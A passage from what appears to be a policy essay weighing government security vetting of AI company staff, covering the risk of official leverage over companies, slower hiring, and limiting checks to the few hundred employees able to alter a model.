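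Government vetting could also give officials power over a company they disagree with. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's conflict with the company. The government would have more leverage in such a conflict if it decided who could work there. It could instead advise the employer and leave the decision to them, although a company that depends on government contracts might find the advice hard to refuse.

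#### Slower research

Investigations for a high-level clearance often take months, and a researcher with other offers may not wait. Splitting knowledge among small teams would also slow the work. But AI companies have accepted large delays for security before. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

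The delay depends mainly on how many people the company vets. Vetting all 5,000 employees in the earlier example would be slow, and most of them can't alter a model. Vetting only the 300 who can would cause much less delay, but the company would also need to vet contractors with similar access and repeat the checks after hiring. The 300 would still include people no check could identify as agents, so their changes to data, code and weights would need the same review as before.
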